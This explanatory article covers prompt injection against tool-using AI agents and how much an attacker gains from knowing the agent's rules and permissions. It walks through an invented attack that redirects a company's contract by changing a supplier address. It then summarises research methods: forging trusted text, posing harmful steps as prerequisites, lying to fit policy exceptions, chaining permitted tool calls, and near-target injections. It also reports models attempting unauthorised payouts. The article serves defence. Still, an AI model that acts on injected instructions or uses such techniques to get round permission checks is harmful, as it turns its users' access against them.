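# Prompt injection by attackers who know an agent's instructions and permissions

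## What is prompt injection, and what might an attacker know about an agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, worded so that the model acts on it regardless of what the developer or user asked for. The term came into use in 2022, when the examples were mostly comic. Prompt injection now matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, because injected text can make an agent send a file to a stranger or overwrite a record, whereas a chatbot would just print the wrong words.

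Some attackers write such text without knowing how the agent is set up. Others know what job the agent does, which tools it can call, what its standing instructions allow and which filters screen its input. A developer needs to know how much that knowledge helps an attacker. If it helps a lot, keeping the instructions secret provides some protection, at least until they leak. Otherwise, secrecy is wasted effort, and the developer can trust only defences that work even when the attacker knows about them.

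### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The model receives a description of the task, the specifications of its tools and the results of its earlier actions, then generates either an answer in plain language or a tool call. A tool is an operation outside the model, such as searching a mailbox, and its specification gives its name, a description and the arguments it accepts. A tool call names one tool and fills in the arguments. The software around the model reads the call and may check it. Unless it blocks the call, the software runs the operation and adds the result to what the model reads at the next step. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, credits an early framework named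 ReAct with making this pattern practical, as a repeated cycle of thought, action and observation.

Take an invented office assistant at a company with many suppliers. It has tools to read incoming mail, edit supplier records and send files. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places before any request) contains two rules:

- The assistant may send files only to addresses in the supplier record.
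- The assistant may update a supplier's address if the request quotes the number of an open invoice, meaning one that the company has not yet paid.

The software enforces both rules as tool permissions. It looks up the destination in the supplier record before the agent sends a file, and looks up the invoice number before the agent changes an address.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a supplier the delivery schedule that came in that morning. The model calls the mail tool and reads the message it returns. It then calls the sending tool with the schedule and the supplier's address, and the software finds the address in the record and sends the file. Anyone could have written the message the model read, so it is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the agent's developer, operator or user may have produced. An attacker who knows both rules could exploit them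 in combination, though each looks sensible alone.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its input is a single sequence of them. Once the office assistant has opened an email, the sequence contains the system prompt, the tool specifications, the employee's request, the model's own earlier output and the text of the email. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers try to keep these apart with role tags, which label each stretch of the sequence as system text, user text, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The labels are ranked: system text takes priority over user text, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are part of the same sequence, so the ranking holds only as far as training has made the model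 respect it.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases in a language called SQL. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can close the field early and add another command. Simon Willison, the programmer who made "prompt injection" a common term, took the name from SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025), he explains that both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

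Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it lacks the same remedy. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately as values. The database engine fixes the command's structure without looking at the values, so no value can become part of the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no counterpart to this, because they only ever predict the next token. In his view, filters, special training and markers around the data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its own. On this view, designers should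 ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and limit the damage with safeguards outside the model.

Ye and colleagues studied how a model internally distinguishes the roles of different pieces of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. For the stretches of model reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 85 percent to the reasoning role with the correct tags in place, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, it gave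 the user role a probability of only 2 percent, so the style of the text outweighed its tag.

Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that injections worked 2 percent of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70 percent when it measured the most. This is a correlation, but another of their experiments supports a causal explanation. When they reworded forged passages of model reasoning to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

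In tests by Ye and colleagues, plain injections without forged reasoning mostly failed, so current models have some resistance. They attribute this to memory of familiar attack patterns, which would give little protection against new wording. That explanation is harder to establish, since a refusal looks the same from outside whether the model has registered the source of the text or recognised a stock phrase. The effect of style is better supported, and it is one reason knowledge could help an attacker, since a person who knows how an agent's trusted text reads can imitate it.

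### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the user of the system types the manipulating text. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of his blog posts, gives the example of a translation app. The developer's whole program is one sentence asking for a French translation, followed by the user's text. A user who types a new instruction instead of text to translate can get a Spanish poem about a pirate.

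In an indirect prompt injection, the manipulating text is in untrusted content that the agent reads during a task. The attacker needs no account on the system and may never see its output. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues first described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023); earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They describe how an attacker can leave the text on a public web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads mail. A short first text can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page steered the model even when the user could not see them.

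One of their delivery methods falls between direct and indirect injection. An attacker's website slips extra text into a passage that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. The user enters the attacker's text and is also the victim of the attack.

Many people use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection, a usage Willison (2024) objected to in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". By his definitions (recorded in maxime, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*), jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection only occurs in applications that join untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Willison argues that developers who confuse the two ignore the problem because they assume the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

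*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, a bad actor works against the intent of the user. This definition excludes the pirate poem, which Willison's includes, so "prompt injection" may refer to different attacks in different papers.

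An employee who types a false claim of authority to bypass the company's instructions to the office assistant is attempting a direct injection. A stranger who hides instructions in an email is attempting an indirect one. Someone who coaxes the underlying model into giving a recipe for a weapon is jailbreaking it, which does not involve the supplier records. Outsiders can reach this assistant only through what it reads, so they would need indirect injection to exploit its permissions.

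### What an attacker may know

Attackers differ in how much they know of all this, and the differences are easiest to see on the office assistant.

| What the attacker knows | What that means for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Some companies let a language model read their mail, and this may be one |
| The likely task | The assistant deals with suppliers' correspondence |
| The tool list | It can read mail, edit supplier records and send files, and each tool takes certain fields |
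| The system prompt and permissions | Files go only to addresses in the record; an open invoice number is enough to change an address |
| The defence | A particular filter screens the mail, or a particular warning surrounds it |
| The model weights | The attacker can run a copy of the model and compute how a change of wording shifts its output |

Security researchers commonly use three older terms to sort attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a white-box attacker sees everything, and a gray-box attacker sees something in between. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) includes attacker knowledge among its headings, and slides by Vassilev on the same subject list all three terms. An SC Media article on an earlier edition of the NIST guide describes black-box attackers as having little or no knowledge of the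 model or its training data.

These terms were developed for single models, and they fit agents loosely. Nasr and colleagues, for example, define white-box access as complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture, parameters, internal states and gradients, which measure how each part of the input affects the output. They distinguish two kinds of black-box access, depending on whether the attacker also sees the probabilities behind the output or only the finished text. These definitions don't cover the supplier record or the invoice rule. An attacker could have white-box access to the assistant's model, by downloading it if its maker has published the weights, without knowing either rule, and a former clerk could know both rules without ever having seen the weights. Each row of the table is therefore best read as a separate piece of knowledge, and an attacker may have any combination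 of them. The first five rows describe black-box or gray-box attackers, and "white-box" strictly applies only to someone who has all the pieces.

Much of the published work assumes that the attacker knows little. Greshake and colleagues argued that prompt injection appeals to attackers partly because it takes less skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. Dong and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who knows or can guess the workflow's purpose and the fields its tools expose, since documentation and the application's visible behaviour often reveal them. The lower levels of attacker knowledge can be hard to separate. Ye and colleagues describe their forged-reasoning attack as black-box, with no access to weights and only a single attempt. But they wrote the forgeries from samples of the target model's reasoning style, so they had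 to know which model they faced and how it writes.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the attacker's best success

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers, including that the system must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except a key, which the owner can replace. Replacing a key is much easier than replacing a system, since a leaked password can be changed in a minute but a leaked system may take a year to redesign. In the office assistant, only the open invoice number resembles a key, and it is a poor one because every supplier with an unpaid bill has such a number.

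Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for their own standard, which asks for two things: the attacker knows the design of the defence and has ample computing power. It helps to keep the two apart. Write K for what the attacker knows and B for the budget, counted in attempts, computing time or hours of work. Fix one agent and one goal, such as getting a certain file sent to an outside address. Let A(K, B) be the set of attacks that someone with this knowledge and budget can find, and let s(a) be the success rate of attack a. The attacker's best success is then

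S(K, B) = max { s(a) : a in A(K, B) }.

The attacker's knowledge K changes which texts they can find, but not s(a), since a given text works equally well whoever wrote it. More knowledge or a larger budget never lowers S, because the attacker can ignore the extra. The value of learning the system prompt, for example, is how much it raises S at the same budget. That increase is small if a blind attack already succeeds nearly every time, and zero if the software makes the goal impossible, since S is then 0 for every K.

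An attacker with enough tries may discover by trial and error what he was never told. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known method that searches with gradients, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. Nobody can send the office assistant 256,000 emails unnoticed, and David C points out that failed tool calls can give away an attacker who is still refining his attack. An attacker who has the model's weights can refine the attack on his own machine, so knowledge of the model also allows him more tries.

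No experiment measures S directly. Researchers run certain attacks and report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two rates can differ widely. An attack that works in 3 percent of independent attempts succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 26 percent of the time, and at least once in a hundred about 95 percent of the time. Studies also define the goal differently. Ye and colleagues counted a success when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server, whereas Dong and colleagues counted proposed tool calls that contained protected data, without sending any data.

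The rate also depends on whether the attack was static or adaptive. A static attack is a text fixed in advance, often taken from a public collection, without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence, typically by trying a candidate and revising it in light of the result. Any attack that a tester runs is only one member of A(K, B), so its success rate is a lower bound on S, and a static attack's rate can be far below S. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that reword the prompt and saw success rates as low as 1 percent with a benchmark's static attacks and above 95 percent with an adaptive search.

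## How does an attacker use knowledge of an agent's instructions and permissions?

Suppose an attacker wants a contract that the office assistant's company is about to send to a supplier. If he knows nothing about the assistant, he might email it an instruction to forward him the contract. Even if the model follows the instruction, the software blocks the call because his address is not in the supplier record. An attacker who knows both rules would not ask for the contract.

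1. He finds the number of an open invoice from that supplier. The rule tells him what to look for, and the number appears on the invoice, on payment reminders and in the files of anyone who handled them.
2. He emails the company in the supplier's name, says that its address for documents has changed, and quotes the number.
3. An employee asks the assistant to work through the morning's mail. The model reads the notice and calls the tool that edits supplier records. The software finds that the invoice is open and allows the change.
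4. A few days later, an employee asks the assistant to send the supplier the contract. The software finds the attacker's address in the record and sends the file there.

The assistant has followed both rules exactly. A filter would find no injected text at the last step, because the employee's own request sends the file. A human clerk could fall for the same email, and fraudsters were sending such emails long before companies had agents. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tried a subtle fraud of this kind on a mock payment agent run by two cheaper models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini. Each model attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials.

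Each of the company's rules protects the contract only under certain conditions, and the software checks none of them.

| Rule | What must be true for it to work | How that fails | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send files only to addresses in the supplier record | Every address in the record belongs to the supplier | The assistant can edit the record, so an attacker gets his address added first | The software sends only to addresses that an employee has confirmed, on a list the assistant cannot edit |
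| Send files only to addresses in the supplier record | Any supplier may see any file | One supplier obtains a file meant for its competitor | The software compares the supplier named on the file with the recipient |
| Change an address if the request quotes an open invoice number | Only the supplier knows the number | Many people handle invoices | An employee confirms the change with the supplier, using contact details already on file |
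| Change an address if the request quotes an open invoice number | The invoice comes from the supplier whose address is changing | A supplier quotes its own invoice to change another's address | The software matches the invoice to the supplier |

The supplier record is an allowlist, a list of addresses that the agent may use without further approval, and the company has let the agent edit it. Mellafe Zuvic argues that such lists must come from data that people control, that no model output may reach them, even indirectly, and that they must stay fixed for the whole conversation. Under this rule, someone has to phone suppliers who move, which is some of the work the company wanted the office assistant to take over.

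### The confused deputy

The attacker used the assistant's access and never gained any of his own. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority for them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) credits the idea to Hardy, who described it in 1988. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent's version this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

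*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between agents and the operating-system programs that the term first described. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority passes to it through a chain of people, companies, software and sometimes other agents. The attacker's request arrives as content in an email or document, whereas an operating system would receive an explicit call.

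The same paper follows one attack through such a chain. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but omits the task's read-only limit. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's email led to the call.

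*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, to mean an agent that fetches something its user has no right to see. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary and gets the figures because the agent, unlike the employee, can read the personnel database. A developer can prevent this by making the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own.

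That remedy would not have protected the contract, since the employee was entitled to send it. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes such cases better, as ambiguity about what the agent's principal (the person it acts for) intended rather than about which principal it serves. The attack therefore passes a check of identity or credentials. To stop it, the software has to examine the particular action, including the address or account number the model filled in.

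### What a rule and a permission are worth to an attacker

The office assistant's system prompt states the company's two rules, and its software also enforces them as tool permissions. The software applies the same test to every call, whatever the model has read. If the rules were only in the system prompt, the model might not follow them.

An attacker who knows a rule that only the model enforces can falsely claim to meet its conditions, or word the injected text so that the model sets the rule aside. If the attack fails, the attacker can try again, since the model may answer differently next time.

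An attacker who knows an agent's enforced permissions knows only which calls will go through. That may help him a great deal, but only if some series of permitted calls leads to his goal. Without this knowledge, the contract thief would have had to guess that this company changes an address for anyone who quotes an open invoice.

Developers can easily think they have enforced more restrictions than they have. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised, so a correctly formed account number passes no matter whose account it is. In a demonstration with LangChain's default code and a simulated merchant, a call redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

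Mellafe Zuvic then placed a check between the model and the tools, with a list of approved accounts outside the model's reach, and the check refused the same call. In a further test, another model attacked the check for 40 rounds and received the reason for every refusal. The attacking model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and the check refused them all. Forty rounds is a small test, but the result fits the reasoning above, because the attacker was learning permissions that left no route to its goal. Knowing the code can still help an attacker if the code has a mistake in it. An earlier version of the check accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic that the comparison with the spending limit failed to catch.

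### Imitating trusted text and posing as a prerequisite

Published attacks use knowledge of an agent's instructions, tools and task in six main ways. An attacker who knows the agent's defence has other options. For example, the defence MELON runs the agent a second time on a dummy task, and an attacker can evade it by writing instructions that do not apply during that run.

An attacker can use this knowledge to imitate the agent's trusted instructions. Nasr and colleagues did this against StruQ, a method that trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. They trained an attacking model to write a passage for the start of the data, using reinforcement learning, which makes attempts similar to successful ones more likely. The attacking model impersonated a system prompt in most attempts against defences of this type, and it succeeded against StruQ in every case they tested. The goal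 was only to make the target model print a set phrase, so the experiment shows that StruQ's separation can fail but does not measure how often an agent would do harm.

Attackers can imitate authority as well as format. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's files and accounts, on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Some of their injections included a forged record of approvals, so that a harmful action seemed to have passed review. Others announced a temporary policy change that allowed the action.

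An attacker who knows the agent's software may not need to forge anything. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw labelled other members' messages in a shared group chat as the user's text. An attacker in the group only had to mention the agent and ask. All 15 such attacks succeeded with each of the five models tested. Email injections with the same five goals succeeded between 2 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the model. The label probably explains much of the gap, but the group-chat and email attacks were also worded differently.

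An attacker can also use this knowledge to present an action as a step that the user's task requires. Nasr and colleagues found such an attack against Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model's attention on the request. The injected text named the user and the tools involved, and claimed that an access policy required some steps before the request could go ahead. Those steps added an outsider to the company's chat workspace. Repeating the request does not help here, because the model would be taking the steps in order to fulfil it.

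Mellafe Zuvic isolates the effect of this framing by presenting each model with the same forbidden action in two ways, as a crude demand and as something the user's task needed. With the second framing, the share of trials in which the model attempted the action rose from 28 to 100 percent for glm-4.7, from 0 to 57 percent for gemma-3-12b-it, and from 3 to 46 percent for mistral-large. The share fell from 24 to 4 percent for Latam-GPT, which was attacked in Spanish, possibly because that model had trouble producing tool calls in the required format. An attacker who knows only the user's likely task can write a plausible requirement. In the office assistant example, an attacker who expects a contract to be sent could describe the change of address as something to settle first.

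### Supplying false facts and leaving out true ones

Many rules have exceptions, and an attacker who has read the rules knows which facts to claim to qualify for one. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested an airline's customer service agent with CRAFT, a set of language models that played dishonest customers and had access to the airline's policy. In one example, a customer whose booking does not qualify for cancellation can falsely say that he bought insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight. The lie works if the agent accepts it without checking the booking.

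The same customer also has to withhold some true facts. If he said that he holds a basic economy ticket, or that he has merely changed his plans, the agent would refuse. Claiming a medical reason works better, since insurance typically covers it. Nakash and colleagues used a separate component to read the policy and list what the customer should avoid saying.

Software can catch a false claim by verifying what the customer says, but it can catch an omission only by checking every condition in the rule, including those that nobody has mentioned.

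In the attack on the office assistant, the only true statement in the email was the invoice number, which was also the only one the software checked. The claim that the supplier had moved was false. The email also didn't mention that the supplier's usual contact knew nothing about it, and no rule required the assistant to ask. The study by Nakash and colleagues concerns direct injection, because the customers talk to the agent themselves. The same reasoning applies to an email from a stranger, although a stranger cannot always see the agent's reply and adjust the story.

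### Combining permitted tools

An attacker who knows an agent's tools and permissions can look for a series of allowed calls that together have a forbidden result. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and then to free disk space by deleting all archives. Each request sounds like housekeeping, but together they destroy the only copy. Access controls that check one call at a time don't catch this, just as they didn't when the office assistant edited an address and later sent a file to it.

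Li and colleagues automated the search for such chains:

1. A language model plans two to six tool calls, of which only the last is harmful.
2. A second model runs the calls in the test environment and repairs any that fail.
3. A third writes innocent-looking requests that would lead to the earlier calls.
4. A fourth asks the real agent for the last call, and has up to three turns to get it.

Across eight models, the attack succeeded in an average of 91.2 percent of 483 cases. The researchers supplied the earlier steps as a ready-made conversation history, so the models could refuse only the last step. On a subset of 390 cases, the full method succeeded 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for a single request for the last step without the history. The history therefore added about 22 percentage points, and in most of the successful cases the agents would have taken the harmful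 step without it.

The attacker in these tests was the user, who knew the tools, the available data and the starting state of the environment, but not the system prompt or the model's weights. Li and colleagues also tried the method on live file and browser tools, where the attacker saw only the tool specifications. It succeeded on 35.5 percent of 32 tasks. Because the tasks and tools were also different, the lower success rate does not show how much the missing knowledge mattered.

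They tested one piece of knowledge more directly by giving the attacking model the exact text of a defence they had added to the agent's system prompt. The attacking model's success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Although it could have ignored the text and continued its gradual approach, it switched to hypothetical or academic framings to try to get around the defence, and these gave the agent new reasons to refuse. The experiment measures only what this attacker did with the knowledge, and a more skilful one might have gained from it.

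### Staying close to the user's task

A model may refuse an instruction unrelated to its task but accept a small change to what it is already doing. An attacker who knows the task can choose a goal that requires only such a change.

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a public competition around goals related to the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Marking messages as read is ordinary for an agent that handles email, but here the user may miss the deadline as a result. Contestants could see the whole conversation up to the injection, including the tools the agent had used, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually see much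 less. Because all the goals were related to the task, the competition cannot show how much that relation helps an attacker.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, made the comparison. They define a near-target prompt injection as one that seeks a result resembling a correct answer but with an incorrect or harmful change. Let y* be a correct outcome of the task, D the set of incorrect or harmful outcomes, and d(y, y*) a measure of how much an outcome y differs from the correct one. The near targets are then

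T = { y in D : d(y, y*) ≤ ε },

where ε sets how large a difference still counts as near. One of their tasks is to schedule a recurring payment of 50 to a certain account. An unrelated target is to change the user's password. An incorrect near target schedules the payment for the wrong day, and a harmful one raises the amount to 51.

To build the test, Gong and colleagues gave a language model the user's request, the relevant documents and a correct outcome. For agent tasks, they added the tool descriptions and some facts about the starting state. The model proposed near targets, each with an instruction meant to bring it about. They asked the model to keep much of the correct outcome in each target, but never computed d. Automated checks then removed targets that were acceptable answers. Three experts reviewed a sample of the remaining agent targets and confirmed 98 percent of the incorrect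 ones and 92 percent of the harmful ones.

Gong and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance and used the same ones on seven models, without tailoring them to any model. They did not count errors that a model also made without an attack. For comparison, they used existing injections with unrelated goals. The agent tasks came from two collections of simulated work. AgentDojo covers banking, chat, travel and office tasks, and AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. The figures below give the percentage of injection points at which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

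| Model | AgentDojo: unrelated | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful | AgentDyn: unrelated | AgentDyn: incorrect | AgentDyn: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
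| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 11.8 |

Attacks with near targets succeeded more often against every model, both in the agent tasks and on ten sets of language tasks such as answering questions from a document. On the language tasks, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 3.2 percent with unrelated goals to 36.7 percent with incorrect near targets and 18.4 percent with harmful ones. In the agent tasks, most of the increase came from incorrect targets, some of which, such as a payment on the wrong day, have no obvious value to an attacker. Harmful targets raised the rate less, by only 1.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 on AgentDojo.

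The two kinds of attack also had different tests for success. An attack with a near target that involved a tool call succeeded as soon as the agent called the right tool with the right values, while an attack with an unrelated goal succeeded only if the simulated environment ended up in the state the attacker wanted. These different tests may explain some of the difference in the agent results.

The experiment changed both the attacker's goal and what the attack's writer knew, so, as Gong and colleagues point out, it does not show that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by staying close to the task. An attacker who needs the user's password changed may find nothing close to the task that achieves it. For developers, the results mean that a model's resistance to unrelated instructions is poor evidence that it will resist instructions close to its task. An office assistant that refuses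 every request to send files to strangers could still accept a new address in what looks like a supplier's routine notice.

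## How much does this knowledge raise the success of attacks?

To measure what knowledge is worth to an attacker, an experiment has to keep the goal the same and change only what the attacker knows. S(K, B) is the best success rate open to an attacker with knowledge K and budget B. Let K1 contain everything in K0 plus one more item, such as the text of the system prompt. The value of that item is

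V = S(K1, B) − S(K0, B),

in percentage points. V is never negative, and it has a ceiling: an attacker who already succeeds 76 percent of the time can gain at most 24 points.

Researchers can only estimate V, by running one attack with the item and another without it. Each attack's success rate is a lower bound on S, so the difference between the two rates can overestimate V if the uninformed attacker searched carelessly. It can also underestimate V, or even be negative, if the informed attacker used the item badly, as the attacking model of Li and colleagues did after reading the text of a defence. A clean comparison needs the same agent, goal and number of attempts, and equally skilled attackers. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. Those that follow used models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are out of date, and the differences between the rates are of more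 interest.

### Knowing the rules

CRAFT, the set of language models that played dishonest airline customers, gives the most direct evidence on how much knowing an agent's rules helps an attacker. Nakash and colleagues at IBM Research built it from four parts, then removed parts to measure how much its success fell.

1. A policy analyser reads the customer's request and the whole policy, and picks out the rules that bear on the request.
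2. A planner writes a strategy, often built on a false premise.
3. An adviser lists true facts that the customer should not mention.
4. A fourth model talks to the agent for up to 30 turns and adjusts to its replies.

The test cases came from τ-bench, an existing set of customer service tasks. τ-bench scores an agent on whether it completes its task, so Nakash and colleagues had to find the tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. They ran an agent without any policy on all 50 airline tasks and picked out the actions it took that the policy doesn't allow. They inspected these by hand and kept 20 tasks, which form the airline half of a new benchmark, τ-break. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the forbidden action, so it fails if the agent gets confused and does nothing, even though the customer's task also goes undone.

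GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent in the comparison below. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the chance of at least one success in two or four runs.

| Attacker | One run | Two runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRAFT | 70.0 | 79.2 | 85.0 |
| Without the adviser | 67.5 | 79.2 | 85.0 |
| Without the policy analyser | 55.0 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Without the planner and the adviser | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
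| Without the planner | 46.6 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| A customer who asks without planning | 42.5 | 53.3 | 60.0 |

The gap of 15 points between the full system and the one without the policy analyser is the nearest thing here to V for knowledge of the rules. It rests on 20 scenarios with four runs each, so 80 runs on each side. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 80 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 80) ≈ 0.076,

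or 7.6 points, and a 95 percent interval would run from about 0 to 30 points.

The runs are not independent, however, because each scenario appears four times and some scenarios are much easier than others. The column for two runs allows a correction. In a scenario where the attack succeeds with probability p, one run fails with probability 1 − p and two runs both fail with probability (1 − p)². The difference is p(1 − p), the variance of a single run. Averaged over the scenarios, it is 0.300 − 0.208 = 0.092 for full CRAFT and 0.450 − 0.317 = 0.133 without the policy analyser. With these values in place of 0.70 × 0.30 and 0.55 × 0.45, the standard error falls to 5.3 points and the interval narrows to about 5 to 25 points. The policy analyser therefore probably helped on these 20 scenarios. For airline requests in general, the interval is wider and could include zero, depending on whether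 both attackers tend to fail on the same scenarios.

Removing the planner lowered the attack's success rate by 23 points, while removing the policy analyser lowered it by 15. An attacker who had the relevant rules but no planner did only 4 points better than a customer who simply asked, which could be chance. Knowing the rules seems to have helped mainly an attacker who could build a story on them. The customer who simply asked had neither the rules nor a plan, so the 27.5-point gap between that customer and the full attacker reflects both knowledge and skill.

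A second attempt raised the attacker's success rate about as much as the policy analysis did. Without the policy analyser, the attacker succeeded at least once in two runs 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent for full CRAFT in a single run. A dishonest customer who has not read the policy can make up most of the difference by starting a second chat, provided the airline does not notice.

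The advantage was smaller on average with other models. Across 25 pairings of five attacking models with five agent models, full CRAFT succeeded in 61.1 percent of airline runs, and the customer without a plan succeeded in 46.7 percent. With GPT-4o as the attacker and DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the two rates were almost equal, at 53.8 and 52.5 percent.

The retail rates were much lower. Nakash and colleagues took 30 requests that complied with the store's policy and added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. An attack succeeded if the agent skipped that step. With GPT-4o as both customer and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 3 of 120 runs (2.5 percent), and the customer without a plan never did. Against Qwen2.5 70B, the weakest of the agents, CRAFT succeeded in 31.7 percent of runs and the customer without a plan in 18.3 percent. Unlike the airline's rules,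 the store's rule has no exceptions that a customer can falsely claim, so an attacker gains less from reading it. That may explain the lower rates, but the two tests also differed in their tasks and tools.

In the airline tests, the model had to apply the policy itself. V could be very different for an agent whose software enforces the rules. In the office assistant example, an attacker who doesn't know that the number of an open invoice unlocks the supplier record will almost never get the contract, while one who knows the rule and can find a number may get it nearly every time. V could then be close to 100 points, but CRAFT offers no evidence either way.

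### Knowing names and tools

Attackers may know details of the setting, such as the user's name and which model runs the agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested the effect of knowing both on attacks against GPT-4o. Its standard injection posed as an important message from the user to the model. The attack succeeded in 45.8 percent of test cases with neither name included and 47.7 percent with both correct names. With 629 test cases, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the increase of 1.9 points could be due to chance.

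Naming the wrong user or model lowered the success rate far more than naming the right one raised it. The rate dropped to 23.2 percent when the message named the wrong user and to 23.7 percent when it named the wrong model. Messages with the right user's name did 23 points better than those with the wrong one, but knowing the name adds only 0.3 points, because an attacker who does not know it can leave it out. On these figures, including a guessed name improves the chance of success only if the attacker is about 99 percent sure of it.

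*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o on 16 banking tasks, where the attacker wanted the agent to email him private data it had seen. Correct names helped a little more than in the first experiment, raising the success rate from 12.7 to 16.8 percent when both were right. Getting either name wrong hurt much less than before, lowering the rate to 11.1 percent. The large penalty for a wrong guess in the first experiment may therefore depend on the task or the attacker's goal.

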